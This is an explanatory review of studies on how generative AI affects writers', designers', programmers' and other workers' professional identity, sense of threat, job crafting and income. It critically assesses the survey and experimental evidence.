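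Only three of the seven predictors were significant when the model included them all. People felt more threatened if they expected to lose status or to have their work changed, and less threatened if they had a strong AI identity. The questions about changed work were mainly about having more tasks and responsibilities, so even a growing role can feel threatening. Fear for job security was not a significant predictor. This is weak support for the idea that a threat to one's expertise differs from a threat to one's employment, because people who fear for their status often fear for their job as well, and a sample of 303 may be too small to separate the two.

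The model explained 56% of the variation in how threatened people felt, which is high for a questionnaire. This may be partly because the questions resembled one another. One item used to measure loss of status was "by the introduction of AI, I am limited in my possibilities", which is close to saying that AI threatens one's identity. Similarly, people who think of AI as part of themselves are unlikely to report that it threatens them.

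*Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* compared four of these threats with how 2,257 employees of a single organisation used AI. The table gives the average level of each threat among junior analysts and directors, on a scale from 1 to 5, and its relation to AI use. An odds ratio above 1 means that people who felt the threat more were more likely to use AI. The last two columns give standardised coefficients, for which zero means no relation.

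| Threat | Analysts | Directors | Uses AI at all (odds ratio) | How often | How long since starting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More tasks and responsibilities | 3.19 | 3.29 | 0.98 | 0.06 (significant) | 0.17 (significant) |
| Less control over work | 2.37 | 2.10 | 1.12 (significant) | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Loss of skills or expertise | 2.76 | 2.47 | 1.04 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| Loss of status or position | 2.31 | 1.84 | 0.90 | −0.06 | −0.09 |

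Analysts worried about their status more than directors did, by about half a standard deviation. But neither group's average rating reached the midpoint of the scale for any threat except more work, so few of these employees can have felt that AI was destroying their profession.

The threats were also weak predictors of AI use. Even together with four features of the job, such as autonomy, they accounted for only about 3% of the differences in how often people used AI and 4% of the differences in how long they had been using it. Whether people used AI at all was more strongly related to having a job that called for varied skills (an odds ratio of 1.37) than to any of the threats. Fear of losing status had no significant relation to any of the three measures of use. The researchers suggest that it may still hold people back from deeper use, because all three estimates are in that direction.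 This is possible, but the effect would be small.

The one firm result about threat is that people who had used AI for longer also expected or saw more new work because of it. The researchers treat time since starting as a sign of deep use, but it mostly shows who began early, and early users have had more time to notice their workload growing. Two of the table's three significant results, for control and frequency, only just passed the usual threshold, and chance can easily produce one such result among twelve estimates.

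These findings are consistent with the survey of 303 people, in which loss of status did matter, because that survey measured how threatened people felt, while the larger one measured what people did. A copywriter may find the chatbot humiliating and still use it every day because the marketing manager expects it.

Both surveys questioned people only once and relied entirely on their own answers, which can produce correlations between things that have no direct connection. If people's general mood has a correlation of 0.5 with their answers about status and 0.5 with their answers about identity, the two sets of answers will have a correlation of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) even if status has no effect on identity. In the survey of 2,257 employees, even AI use was self-reported, and people may overstate it to an employer that is promoting AI, or forget how often they used it. Software records would show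 actual use. Repeated surveys, like the British one from 2014, are better for establishing the order of events, and randomised experiments are best for establishing cause.

### An experiment with people playing journalists

In *Between the Spark and the System*, Zwingmann, Pflanzer and colleagues report an experiment in which 400 people in Britain took the role of journalists and wrote a short article with AI. Participants were randomly assigned to what the researchers call augmentation or automation. In the augmentation half, people wrote a full draft of about 100 words and could then have the AI polish it. In the automation half, they entered a title and some keywords and could edit the finished draft the AI returned. Both groups used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, through the same web page.

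Afterwards, people rated how far the article felt like their own and how far they had felt like a journalist, on seven-point scales.

| | Wrote first, AI polished | AI wrote first | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt ownership of the article | 5.45 | 3.97 | About 1.0 |
| Identity as a journalist | 5.14 | 4.37 | About 0.5 |

These effects are large by the standards of the questionnaires. The researchers conclude that ownership explains the whole difference in identity. In their model, writing first raised ownership by about 1.5 points, and each additional point of ownership was associated with 0.66 points more identity. Multiplying the two gives about 1.0 point, which is more than the actual difference of 0.77.

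The first half of that explanation is much firmer than the second. Who wrote first was decided at random, so the difference in ownership must come from the way people worked with the AI. But the amount of ownership each person felt was not assigned at random, and someone who enjoyed pretending to be a journalist may have felt closer to both the role and the article. The questions about the article and the role were also asked together and in similar words. People were asked whether they felt proud of the article and whether they felt proud to take on the role of a journalist.

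People who had written the article were more likely to say that it felt like a product of their own efforts than people who had typed in keywords. This difference is not very surprising, because both groups were describing what they had done. The experiment had no group that wrote without AI, so it shows that writers keep more of their creative role when AI polishes their text than when it drafts the text, but not whether polishing strengthens or weakens their identity as writers compared with working alone.

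Zwingmann and colleagues expected the effect to be stronger when the subject mattered, so they gave half the participants an article on the teacher shortage and the other half one on pineapple on pizza. The subject made no difference. Perhaps participants didn't have enough time to become attached to the article on teachers, since the median time for the whole study was eleven minutes.

Most importantly, the researchers recruited paid participants from the study website Prolific rather than journalists, and asked them about a role they had held for a few minutes. A professional with years of training and published work might not be bothered by one automated draft, but also has far more to lose and may face such drafts every day. The retailer's copywriter, who polishes the chatbot's drafts, works much like the group with the lower scores, but we cannot tell from the experiment how the copywriter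 will feel after a year.

### What programmers, scientists and coaches say

Schmitt, Gajos and Mokryn (2024), in *Generative AI in the Software Engineering Domain*, studied professionals, whom the experiment left out. In mid-2023 they surveyed software engineers at a mid-sized American company, received 35 replies, and interviewed eleven engineers, six junior and five senior. They interpreted the answers using self-determination theory, which holds that people need to feel competent, in charge of what they do (autonomy) and connected to others (relatedness).

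| Need | Junior engineers | Senior engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | AI saves time, but relying on it may stop them learning | AI has little to add to their own work |
| Autonomy | They want to take pride in code that is really theirs | They remain responsible for what juniors do with AI's advice |
| Relatedness | Seniors seem stuck in their old ways, yet juniors want to learn from them | Juniors may use AI without understanding the code |

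Some juniors used AI less to protect their skills. One tried to work out problems alone first, although it took longer, because going straight to ChatGPT "harms me in the long run". Exposure scores measure how much time AI saves, so they entirely miss the threat that saving time this way poses to workers' skills.

Hardly anyone thought that AI threatened their own position. A junior engineer was concerned "not for myself, but for people who come after me". Seniors thought the risk fell on customer support and juniors, much as Hasan's Bangladeshi freelancers had thought it fell on beginners. Schmitt and colleagues call such reasoning identity protection. It may keep people calm, but it can also be correct, as payroll data show worse outcomes for young workers than for experienced ones.

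Eleven people at one company are too few to show how juniors and seniors differ in general. Company policy also affected what they said. Management held hackathons to encourage AI projects, but the legal department forbade staff to give ChatGPT confidential material, so some engineers avoided using it at work. One senior engineer was not very worried because the AI didn't write the functions in their code, but AI has become far better at programming since 2023, so that reassurance may not have lasted.

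Butollo, Haase and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in a German study, *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work*. They interviewed 16 experts on programming, science and coaching between May 2023 and March 2024, and found that arguing about AI and trying it out led people to identify the core of their profession and value it more highly.

What workers saw as the core of their job differed between fields. A programmer who both developed and ran systems said that writing code took up only 30% to 40% of the working day. For the programmers, the core was understanding a problem and knowing whether a solution would work. They worried little about authorship, since developers have always copied code from one another. Coaches would let AI do their scheduling and invoices but saw the relationship with the client as the real work. Scientists were divided. One interviewee explained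 that writing up a method can be routine in biochemistry, whereas in the humanities writing is the research, so a chatbot that drafts the text takes over the part that matters.

It is not clear whether these professions discovered their core or were defending themselves. One coach couldn't imagine a machine learning to read a client's reactions, which Schmitt and her co-authors might well have called identity protection. Several of the experts spoke for associations, publishers or funders, so they had a reason to insist that the profession is irreplaceable. If the professions redefined their core every time AI improved, that would suggest a defence, but Butollo and colleagues interviewed people only once.

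Some answers sound like more than self-comfort. Interviewees worried that junior programmers would not gain the experience needed to judge AI's code, and that scientists who stopped writing abstracts would forget how. They also expected AI to take over a large part of junior developers' tasks. People who only wanted reassurance would have had little reason to raise these concerns. One senior programmer thought banning ChatGPT would be pointless and proposed instead teaching juniors for 15 minutes a week to recognise bad suggestions.

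The researchers also surveyed 331 ChatGPT users in the three fields, in the United States and Europe. Answers were broadly similar across fields, but the researchers had excluded people who did not use ChatGPT, including anyone who had rejected AI because it conflicted with their idea of the profession.

Workers who know what is core to their profession may still find that no one will pay for it. Butollo and colleagues warn that cheap, automated, "good-enough" versions of that work could become normal and hollow out professions.

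### Effects on performance and health

Psychologists have studied job insecurity and performance for decades, and most research suggests that insecurity is linked with worse performance. The British surveys from 2014 and 2016 cite several reviews that report this link. *A Meta-Analysis of Job Insecurity and Employee Performance* (Sverke, Låstad and colleagues, 2019) is more cautious, describing the number of studies as still limited and their results as somewhat mixed.

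The results may be mixed because people respond differently to job insecurity. Some work harder to avoid losing their job, while others see no point in making an effort for an employer who may drop them. The results also depend on how researchers measure performance, and Sverke and colleagues set out to compare workers' own ratings with their supervisors', and one-off surveys with repeated ones. Anxious people may judge their own work too harshly. Supervisors' ratings avoid that problem but can introduce another, because workers whose supervisors think badly of their work have good reason to feel insecure.

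Little of this evidence concerns AI, although it is consistent with the Gallup panel, in which fearful workers were less engaged and more burned out. But a worker who fears AI can also respond by learning to use it, and may then produce more than before while feeling worse. Employers have good reason to expect harm from frightening their staff, but they can't tell from the older research how much harm to expect.

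Psychiatrists have begun to treat fear of AI as a clinical problem. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review, describes the fear of losing one's role to AI as a threat to identity, belonging and self-worth as well as to income. McNamara and Thornton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Replacement Dysfunction (AIRD)*, propose that name for an intense and lasting fear of losing one's job or becoming obsolete because of AI. They describe symptoms such as insomnia, hopelessness and loss of professional identity in people who have no other psychiatric disorder that would explain them.

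McNamara and Thornton, two psychiatrists at the University of Florida, proposed this condition. It is not an established diagnosis and does not appear in the DSM, the American manual of mental disorders. Their paper contains no data from patients, and its symptom patterns are predictions of what clinicians may see. They cite surveys in which people who were anxious about automation slept worse, but poor sleep can also make people anxious.

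They also offer a short screening questionnaire. Patients rate five statements from 0 to 4, and a total of 10 or more "may indicate" distress that deserves a closer look. Nobody has yet tested the questionnaire or the threshold, as the authors acknowledge. Three of the statements are about worry over replacement, skills becoming obsolete and trouble imagining a future in one's career, so a high score might sometimes reflect little more than an accurate view of the market. For example, a freelance copywriter who had lost most of their clients could answer these with 4, 4 and 2 and reach 10 without avoiding the news or feeling distressed about changes at work, which the other two statements cover.

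McNamara and Thornton accept that such fears can be a reasonable response to real events, and advise clinicians to tell patients so. Much of the treatment they suggest doesn't depend on the new label. For example, a doctor can offer cognitive behavioural therapy to a designer who lies awake worrying about Midjourney, as they would to anyone else with insomnia. Therapy can't bring back lost clients, but it can help people find a sense of worth outside their jobs.

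## What writers report about work and identity

Some writers respond to AI by changing their own jobs before an employer or client does. Psychologists call this job crafting. People can change their tasks, their working relationships or how they see their role. Approach crafting adds more of what they value, and avoidance crafting cuts back what they dislike. The furniture retailer's copywriter would be approach crafting if they started interviewing the people who build the chairs, asked another writer for feedback, or came to see themselves as responsible for the brand's voice. Turning down rush jobs would be avoidance crafting.

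Varanasi, Wiesenfeld and Nov (2025) used this idea in *AI Rivalry as a Craft* to study 25 American writing professionals, from poets and journalists to paralegals. They interviewed each for over an hour between March and June 2024. The writers averaged more than 17 years' experience and had known about AI writing tools for at least a year. The researchers chose people with varied jobs and views of AI, so the number who resisted it does not measure how common resistance is among writers.

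They sorted what the writers did into four strategies.

| | Adds to the role | Cuts the role back |
|---|---|---|
| Resists AI | Human-driven expansion | Human-driven localisation |
| Adopts AI | AI-driven expansion | AI-driven delegation |

### Four ways of changing the job

Writers who pursued human-driven expansion made their own part in the work larger and easier to see. One journalist protected his identity in his editor's eyes by keeping a log of which articles he had written himself and which he had produced with AI. He listed investigations and features but left out press releases and routine events, which evidently mattered less to his reputation. A brand writer protected her own sense of identity in private. Her agency made its writers generate drafts with AI and then edit them, so she slipped in a few paragraphs of her own, which "keeps my writer spirit alive".

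Another journalist, at a local newspaper, added interviews with residents and details of nearby businesses to his articles to compete with websites that mass-produce AI articles. AI systems that search the web can now gather published local information, so the interviews will probably remain an advantage for longer than the business details.

In human-driven localisation, writers retreat to a smaller market that still values human work. A poet at a children's publisher presented her work as "boutique" and saw publications in her community banning AI text. The brand writer vetted potential clients through online groups because she did not want to be seen as pro-AI. Both kept their identity by working with people who shared their values. But the same category includes a screenwriter who kept AI out of her work by doing less research and fewer revisions, because clients wanted scripts fast and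 cheap. Varanasi and colleagues warn that such cuts make human writing harder to distinguish from AI's.

AI-driven expansion means using AI to do more or better work. A social media writer asked ChatGPT for ten versions of the short summary that a search engine shows under a link, then combined the parts he liked. Using AI also created work. A paralegal had to set aside two to three hours at a time for prompting because she lost track of what she was doing if she stopped halfway. The researchers call such effort AI managerial labour and argue that it can cancel out the time AI saves.

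Writers who delegated to AI mostly gave it tedious work, such as background research, but four also gave it important tasks that they found difficult. One marketing writer, a technical writer by training, used it to write copy in a "bubbly" and "techy" voice that he could recognise but struggled to produce himself. The retailer's copywriter is proudest of that skill, but the marketing writer found the work a chore, so handing it over may not have hurt his identity, although it made him less likely to learn the skill. The owner of a science publishing house went further and replaced the entire writing staff with ChatGPT, which made the owner's own job more pleasant.

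The study found that resisters changed both their identity and their working practices, while adopters changed only their practices. The researchers suggest that creative writers see AI as a competitor with an identity of its own. But resistance was also more common among screenwriters and poets than among technical writers, whose self-image may already have depended less on their prose. The sample of 25 people is too small to separate the effect of the job from the effect of the attitude.

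Some adopters may also have been building an identity that the researchers did not count. One paralegal tested an AI company's model without pay and shared what she learned with her professional associations. She said she got "to be at the forefront of the innovation", which sounds like more than a change in how she worked.

*Rivalry as a Craft*, NYU Tandon's summary of the study, describes writers as "active crafters of their professional futures" rather than passive victims. That description fits the people interviewed, whom the researchers chose partly because they had enough freedom to change their work, much better than it fits the publisher's dismissed staff. The study did not measure whether any of the strategies preserved a writer's income.

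### Rivalry and collaboration as separate attitudes

To test these ideas on more people, Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) surveyed 403 writers through the study website Prolific for *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI*. They recruited only people working full-time in writing-focused fields and sought both positive and negative views of AI.

Writers rated nine statements from 1 to 7. Six measured rivalry, such as "I consider Generative AI to be a rival at work". Three of those six came from an existing questionnaire about rivalry between people, and the other three drew on the interviews. The remaining three statements measured collaboration, including "To achieve positive results in work, I must collaborate with Generative AI". The average rating was 3.81 for rivalry and 4.90 for collaboration.

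A single scale from rival to collaborator would place writers who see AI as both in the middle, along with writers who see it as neither. The retailer's copywriter might depend on the chatbot to meet deadlines and still want to write better than it does. With separate scales for rival and collaborator, that copywriter would score high on both, while a colleague who barely thinks about AI would score low on both.

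The table shows how each attitude related to what writers reported about their work, with the other attitude, age, sex and education held constant. The coefficients are standardised, so a coefficient of 0.234 for rivalry means that writers one standard deviation higher in rivalry scored 0.234 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

| Outcome | Rivalry | Collaboration |
|---|---|---|
| Changing their tasks | 0.223 | 0.480 |
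| Changing their working relationships | 0.303 | 0.231 |
| Changing how they see their role | 0.227 | 0.382 |
| Effort on skills, overall | 0.234 | 0.077 (not significant) |
| Effort on thinking skills | 0.141 | 0.133 |
| Effort on writing skills | 0.205 | 0.000 (not significant) |
| Productivity | 0.046 (not significant) | 0.314 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.014 (not significant) | 0.194 |

Rivalry and collaboration were both associated with more job crafting. Rivalry was more strongly associated with building and changing working relationships, as the researchers had predicted, while collaboration was more strongly associated with reorganising tasks. Only rivalry was associated with more effort on skills overall, and only collaboration with higher productivity and satisfaction.

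Two of the paper's broader conclusions go beyond these numbers. Its abstract describes collaboration as coming "at the cost of long-term skill deterioration", but writers who collaborated more did not report less effort on their skills. Collaboration had a close to zero relation to skill effort overall and a positive relation to effort on thinking skills. The researchers also predicted that rivalry would go with lower satisfaction, and they treat this prediction as supported, but rivalry had no measurable relation to satisfaction when they looked at it separately from collaboration.

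The survey could not show whether skills had deteriorated, because it asked how much effort people now put into developing 21 skills compared with before they used generative AI. More effort may mean that a writer is improving, or that clients have become harder to please. The best evidence of loss comes from the written comments. A healthcare copywriter whose agency required AI said that it took "some of the 'spark'" out of the work, so the copywriter no longer put in the same energy. A copywriter in the technology industry, who also worked with AI but did not describe being required to, reported putting more effort into brand voice and emotional storytelling.

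### Whether writers do best with both

Varanasi and colleagues conclude that writers do best when they score high on both rivalry and collaboration. To test the combination, they used response surface analysis, which predicts an outcome from both attitudes at once:

outcome = b₀ + b₁R + b₂C + b₃R² + b₄RC + b₅C²

R is a writer's rivalry and C is their collaboration, each measured in points above or below the average. A standard regression stops after b₂C, so each extra point of rivalry always has the same effect. The squared terms let that effect grow or shrink at higher levels. The RC term lets the effect of rivalry depend on how much the writer collaborates.

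The coefficient b₄, which would be positive if rivalry and collaboration strengthened each other, was negative for all four outcomes: −0.042 for job crafting, −0.040 for satisfaction, −0.012 for productivity and −0.002 for effort on skills. Only the job crafting result was statistically significant. The model predicts job crafting 0.24 points above average for a writer who is one point above average on rivalry alone, and 0.18 points above average for a writer who is one point above average on collaboration alone. For a writer who is one point above average on both, it predicts 0.37 points, less than the 0.42 obtained by adding the separate effects.

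Writers who score high on both collaboration and rivalry do the most job crafting because each is separately related to it and the two relations add up. There is no sign in the data of the "productive tension" that the researchers describe. The response surface model predicted productivity somewhat better than the simpler regression, but its only significant extra term was collaboration squared, which does not involve rivalry.

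The researchers also used an algorithm to sort the writers into four groups. Three groups fit the data slightly better, but four matched the theory. The last two columns give average ratings out of 7, some of them calculated from the reported differences between groups.

| Group | Writers | Rivalry | Collaboration | Productivity | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low on both | 65 | 2.66 | 3.86 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
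| Mainly collaboration | 108 | 2.66 | 6.33 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Mainly rivalry | 84 | 4.37 | 2.53 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| High on both | 146 | 4.86 | 5.67 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Writers who mainly collaborated were more productive than every other group, including writers high on both attitudes. They were also the only group clearly more satisfied than writers low on both. The evidence for combining the attitudes comes from working relationships and skills. Writers high on both did the most to change their working relationships, and they put about half a point more effort into their skills than writers low on both. But the four groups did not differ significantly in the effort they put into writing skills, which are probably the closest to a writer's professional identity.

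A balance is therefore best only for someone who values those gains more than current satisfaction and productivity. It may be a sensible choice for a copywriter who expects the chatbot to improve, but the survey did not follow anyone long enough to show whether it is.

Employers may also explain some of the differences between the groups. Among writers high on both, 59% said their workplace encouraged AI use. Writers who were mainly rivalrous were the most likely to be self-employed or to work somewhere that discouraged AI. A supportive employer could make people both more willing to collaborate with AI and happier in their jobs. Job satisfaction could also make writers less rivalrous, since a writer whose job feels safe has less reason to treat a chatbot as an opponent.

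The writers rated all the outcomes themselves, including productivity, which the survey measured with statements such as "I managed my time well". The researchers acknowledge this limitation, and add that Prolific may attract people who like AI. The survey also missed writers who had already left the trade. If dissatisfied writers who saw AI as a rival were more likely to leave, their absence could hide a link between rivalry and dissatisfaction.

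### What writers say about income and replacement

The largest recent survey of writers is Gotham Ghostwriters' *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (2025), which covers 1,190 writing professionals, such as content marketers, copywriters and journalists, and 291 fiction authors. Gotham, an American ghostwriting agency, recruited them through sponsors such as writers' associations and newsletters. The professionals had an average age of 51 and a median income of $91,200, so the survey probably represents established writers better than beginners.

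*The Impact of Generative AI on the Novel*, by the University of Cambridge researcher Collett (2025), reports on British novelists. Between February and May 2025, 258 published novelists, 90% of them with traditional publishers, answered an anonymous survey, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*.

The best-known figures for translators are older and come from a January 2024 survey by the Society of Authors, a British association, which invited its 12,500 members and other authors to take part. The European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports the results, and Publishers Weekly repeated some of them in an article on calls for AI regulation.

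| Survey | Already lost work or income to AI | Expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Gotham Ghostwriters, 2025 | 40% of 806 freelancers and small-agency writers had less income | 73% of writing professionals expected fewer opportunities within five years |
| Collett, 2025 | 39% of novelists had less income | 51% thought AI likely to replace their work entirely; 85% expected lower income |
| Society of Authors, January 2024 | 36% of translators had lost work | 65% of fiction writers and 57% of non-fiction writers expected lower income |

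Losses are common across the results, but people who had lost work to AI had more reason to respond. Liang, Barrington and colleagues (2025) found that most of the writers and illustrators they surveyed for *Australian Authors' Sentiment on Generative AI* thought AI might displace their current paid work. The Australian Society of Authors supported the study.

The 51% of novelists who called replacement likely is far more than the 6% of employed Americans who told Ipsos that AI would replace their job. Calling replacement likely is a weaker claim than predicting it outright, but this can hardly explain the whole gap. Fear is also low among people who use AI for writing at work, most of whom are not paid for the text itself.

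Gotham emphasises the advantages of using AI, reporting a median income of $120,100 for the most advanced users and $73,400 for non-users. Some of this gap may simply reflect what each occupation pays, since 26% of content marketing writers were advanced users, against 6% of journalists and 2% of copy editors. Among freelancers and small-agency writers, even advanced users were more likely to report that AI had reduced demand for their work (35%) than increased it (21%).

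Twenty-five percent of writing professionals had considered leaving the career because of AI, with little difference between advanced users (22%) and non-users (24%). But 57% of advanced users called AI a positive force for the profession, compared with 3% of non-users. Apparently, a writer can approve of AI, earn well with it and still consider leaving. One speechwriter who used AI weekly found it demoralising that the audience often cared less about accuracy and quality than about having a finished text.

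Awareness of job losses is also more widespread than the losses themselves. Ten percent of respondents at larger organisations said their employer had laid off writers because of AI, while 43% of all writing professionals knew at least one writer who had lost a job to it. Several respondents may know the same dismissed writer.

### Commercial writing and work under the author's name

In Gotham Ghostwriters' survey, journalists and speechwriters were among the most pessimistic, with 77% and 80% expecting fewer opportunities, although journalists usually have a byline and speechwriters usually do not. Writers with bylines might be expected to feel safer, because readers often choose a book for its author but rarely care who wrote a product description. The shares were 70% for non-fiction authors, 68% for content marketing writers and 59% for technical writers. Pessimism did not closely follow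 recorded losses either, since content marketing writers were less pessimistic than journalists even though content writing has declined greatly on Upwork. Journalists use AI less than content marketers do, and non-users were generally more pessimistic.

Novelists also depend on commercial work. Collett told the University of Cambridge that most authors do not earn enough from novels alone, and that AI is reducing the copywriting and translation work that supports them. Suppose a novelist earns £4,000 a year from books and £6,000 from copywriting. If half the copywriting disappears, their income falls by 30%, even if no readers switch to AI novels. The 39% of novelists who reported lost income may therefore include people whose fiction is selling as well as before. They can still think of themselves as novelists, but may have less time to write novels.

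Some novelists also reported finding books on Amazon that carried their names but that they had not written, which harms both their sales and their reputation. Novelists and publishing professionals thought genre fiction was most at risk. Sixty-six percent called romance authors "extremely threatened", and about 60% said the same of thriller and crime writers. They thought literary fiction was least at risk, according to Collett.

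Experiments cast doubt on the idea that literary quality will protect writers' work from AI. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human* (2025) compares AI with writers trained in Master of Fine Arts programmes, the main American postgraduate courses in creative writing. Readers preferred the text from AI trained on published books. However, the writers and the AI both followed detailed instructions about content, whereas novelists also decide what to write about. Readers may also buy a novelist's next book because they liked the last one.

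Some writers found it painful to learn that they had such a preference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports interviews with 21 writers who had compared texts without knowing the source and then learned that AI had written the ones they preferred. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some began to doubt their professional judgement. They also came to see the purpose of writing less in the beauty of the result and more in the process and the writer's intention. This may be a real insight, or a way to protect a professional identity that they can no longer base on the quality of their work. Either way, this view suits work published under an author's name better than commercial copy, because a retailer pays for the finished page, not the copywriter's intentions.

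Many novelists protect their identity by keeping AI away from the creative part of their work. Sixty-seven percent never use it, and 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels. Some fiction authors in the Gotham survey saw authorship differently. One who used AI daily had ideas for at least 60 books and wanted to share them all before dying, which was impossible at a human pace of one a year. In that survey, 9% of fiction authors who used AI had considered giving up because of it, compared with 26% of those who did not. The gap among other writers was negligible. Fiction authors may be freer to decide what AI does for them, whereas many commercial writers must accept a client's or manager's choice.

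Sellers can advertise work under an author's name as human-written, a defence against AI that routine copy mostly lacks. The independent publisher Bluemoose Books plans to stamp its covers to show that it does not use AI. The novelist Tracy Chevalier compares human-written novels to hand-knitted jumpers, which cost more than the machine-made ones that most people buy. Others in the Cambridge study predicted that the human novel would become a luxury item. Such a market could preserve the professional identity of the writers who remain in it, but it would probably support far fewer writers.

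## What designers and illustrators report about work and identity

Some illustrators refuse to use generative AI for any part of their work and already sell it as human-made, as Chevalier expects novelists to do. Designers who plan brands, websites or apps for clients have been more willing to treat generative AI as a tool, although it makes them less sure what they are good at. Many people do both kinds of work.

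### What professional artists report

*How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 people conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Anyone who had earned money from visual art could take part, including illustrators, graphic designers and tattoo artists. Art was the main source of income for three-quarters of them.

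| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Dislike generative AI | 99% (92% strongly) |
| Never use it in their work | 85% |
| Feel that they compete with it | 80% |
| Have fewer opportunities to earn because of it | 90% |
| Have less job security or a less stable clientele | 75% |
| Have a lower income | 54% |

The first author, a professional illustrator, recruited 35 respondents by handing out flyers at a convention and asking trusted artists to pass the survey on. The other 343 answered an invitation that artists in the author's network shared on social media, and they had to show evidence of their profession, such as a portfolio. That check kept out impostors but did not make the group typical of the profession. Respondents were not paid, and the invitation described the survey as a study of AI's effects on the workplace. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have attracted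 people with strong and negative views.

This bias affects some of the percentages more than others. If artists were evenly split over AI, a figure of 99% would require those who disliked it to be about a hundred times as likely to answer as the rest, which is hard to believe even for a survey that spread through friends. But if artists who had lost income were just twice as likely to answer as the others, a true share of 37% would show up as 54%. The survey is therefore fairly good evidence that dislike of AI is widespread among artists, but poor evidence of how many have lost income.

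The CREAATIF project, a collaboration between British researchers and creative workers' unions, surveyed 283 people between June and October 2024 and found similar figures for job security and pay. Katell, Aitken and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Creative Industries and GenAI*.

| | Jiang and colleagues | Katell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Less job security | 75% (or a less stable clientele) | 68% |
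| Lower income or pay | 54% | 55% |
| Use or have used generative AI in their work | 15% | 31% |

The agreement is less reassuring because three-quarters of the British respondents belonged to a union, and unions distributed the first half of the survey. Only 31 respondents worked in visual arts and design, far fewer than in performing arts or writing. None of the 31 thought AI had made their job more secure. Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* gives a total of 335 participants, including 52 who attended workshops.

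The British results as a whole also look milder than these three rows suggest. QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Perceptions* reports that, for most aspects of their jobs, respondents most often said AI had made no difference. They were more pessimistic about the future than about what had happened to them so far, according to the centre's *Key Findings* page. Many were probably insecure before AI arrived. In early 2025, the entertainment union Bectu asked 5,597 British creative workers about their jobs in general, and only 20% felt secure.

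Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes evidence from more than 10,000 illustrators, writers, musicians and other creators, including accounts of cancelled commissions. The Association of Illustrators and four other creators' organisations published it to call for government action. The large sample reduces random error, but the results may still be skewed by who chose to answer.

### How refusal works in practice

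People who never use AI at work are not always protesting against it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes the 85% as artists who "completely refused to use it at all", but some of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had tried AI tools and given up because the results were unusable. Others stopped on principle, including an illustrator who stopped using Midjourney after learning that its makers had used artists' pictures without permission.

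Artists who object to generative AI have to keep working to avoid it. One illustrator stopped using Adobe's software entirely for fear that clients' work would be used to train AI. A graphic designer had not updated Photoshop "in ages" but still had to keep turning off new features. Artists who avoid the tools still encounter the images. Forty-five percent came across AI-generated images in their work every day, and some clients sent them as a starting point for a commission.

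Artists can most easily refuse to use AI when the people they work for don't want it either. One comics artist had attracted clients partly by not using AI. Many conventions ban AI images from the tables where artists sell their work. A scientific illustrator wrote that art directors "will blacklist immediately" anyone they catch using AI.

About a third of respondents said their clients or superiors discouraged the use of AI, a third said they encouraged it, and a third reported neither. Most of those who were discouraged were freelancers or worked directly with clients, who worried about copyright, confidentiality and their own reputation. Those who were encouraged tended to be employees. One respondent's former boss said employees needed to "embrace Ai" if they wanted a future in the company, although departments that tried it reported mixed results. The evidence for this difference between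 freelancers and employees comes from written comments, not a count by employment type. Artists who dislike AI also choose clients who agree with them, so freelancers' clients in general may be less opposed to AI than these clients are.

A client who rejects AI may let a freelancer keep working the same way, but this doesn't guarantee the same amount of work. In the CREAATIF survey, 61% of freelancers and self-employed people said AI had reduced their pay, compared with 30% of employees. The sample included 62 employees, so a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance, though the two groups may also have done different kinds of work.

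Artists with little money at stake refuse AI too. For *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*, Taylor, Mire and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States in spring 2024. Only one earned a living mainly from art. One artist felt guilty about once asking ChatGPT to explain a technical concept, and called it "almost a type of betrayal to my values". Another had stopped posting art online and showed it only in person, which keeps it out of training data but also hides it from possible buyers.

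Taylor and colleagues also cite an American survey in which disabled and transgender people viewed AI more negatively than others did. A quarter of Jiang and colleagues' respondents were disabled and about a fifth were transgender, which may have increased the dislike of AI in that sample. The two studies share an author and a university, and both recruited online.

### Proving that a person drew it

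Artists who don't use AI may still have to prove it. One of Jiang and colleagues' respondents had seen other artists falsely accused of using AI and now recorded themselves making most pieces. A British writer and illustrator in the CREAATIF study spent more time online proving that their work came from a "real person", and said that administration to protect it, which is unpaid, now took up most of their working time.

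In some Chinese communities that commission anime-style characters, members settle accusations of AI use with a livestreamed drawing bet, the *AI duidu*. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people who had taken part. The accuser challenges the artist, and both usually give an intermediary a stake, often two or three times the price of a commission. The artist then draws a new picture live, usually on a similar subject to the disputed one. Experienced artists and commissioners compare the two pictures and vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed one. In one case, 157 of 202 voters decided that the artist had.

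Drawing on a livestream shows that an accused artist can draw, but not that they drew a particular picture themselves. A skilled artist who used AI to save time can pass, and an honest one can do badly because of nerves or tiredness. One accused artist had to draw for four hours after a full day's work. Some artists avoided ordinary corrections because redrawing a line might look suspicious. Refusing to livestream also makes an artist look guilty.

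Accusers won most of the bets. One participant suggested this was because people seldom challenge artists whose work has no obvious problems. Only three of the 17 interviewees had been accused themselves, and nobody knows how many verdicts were wrong.

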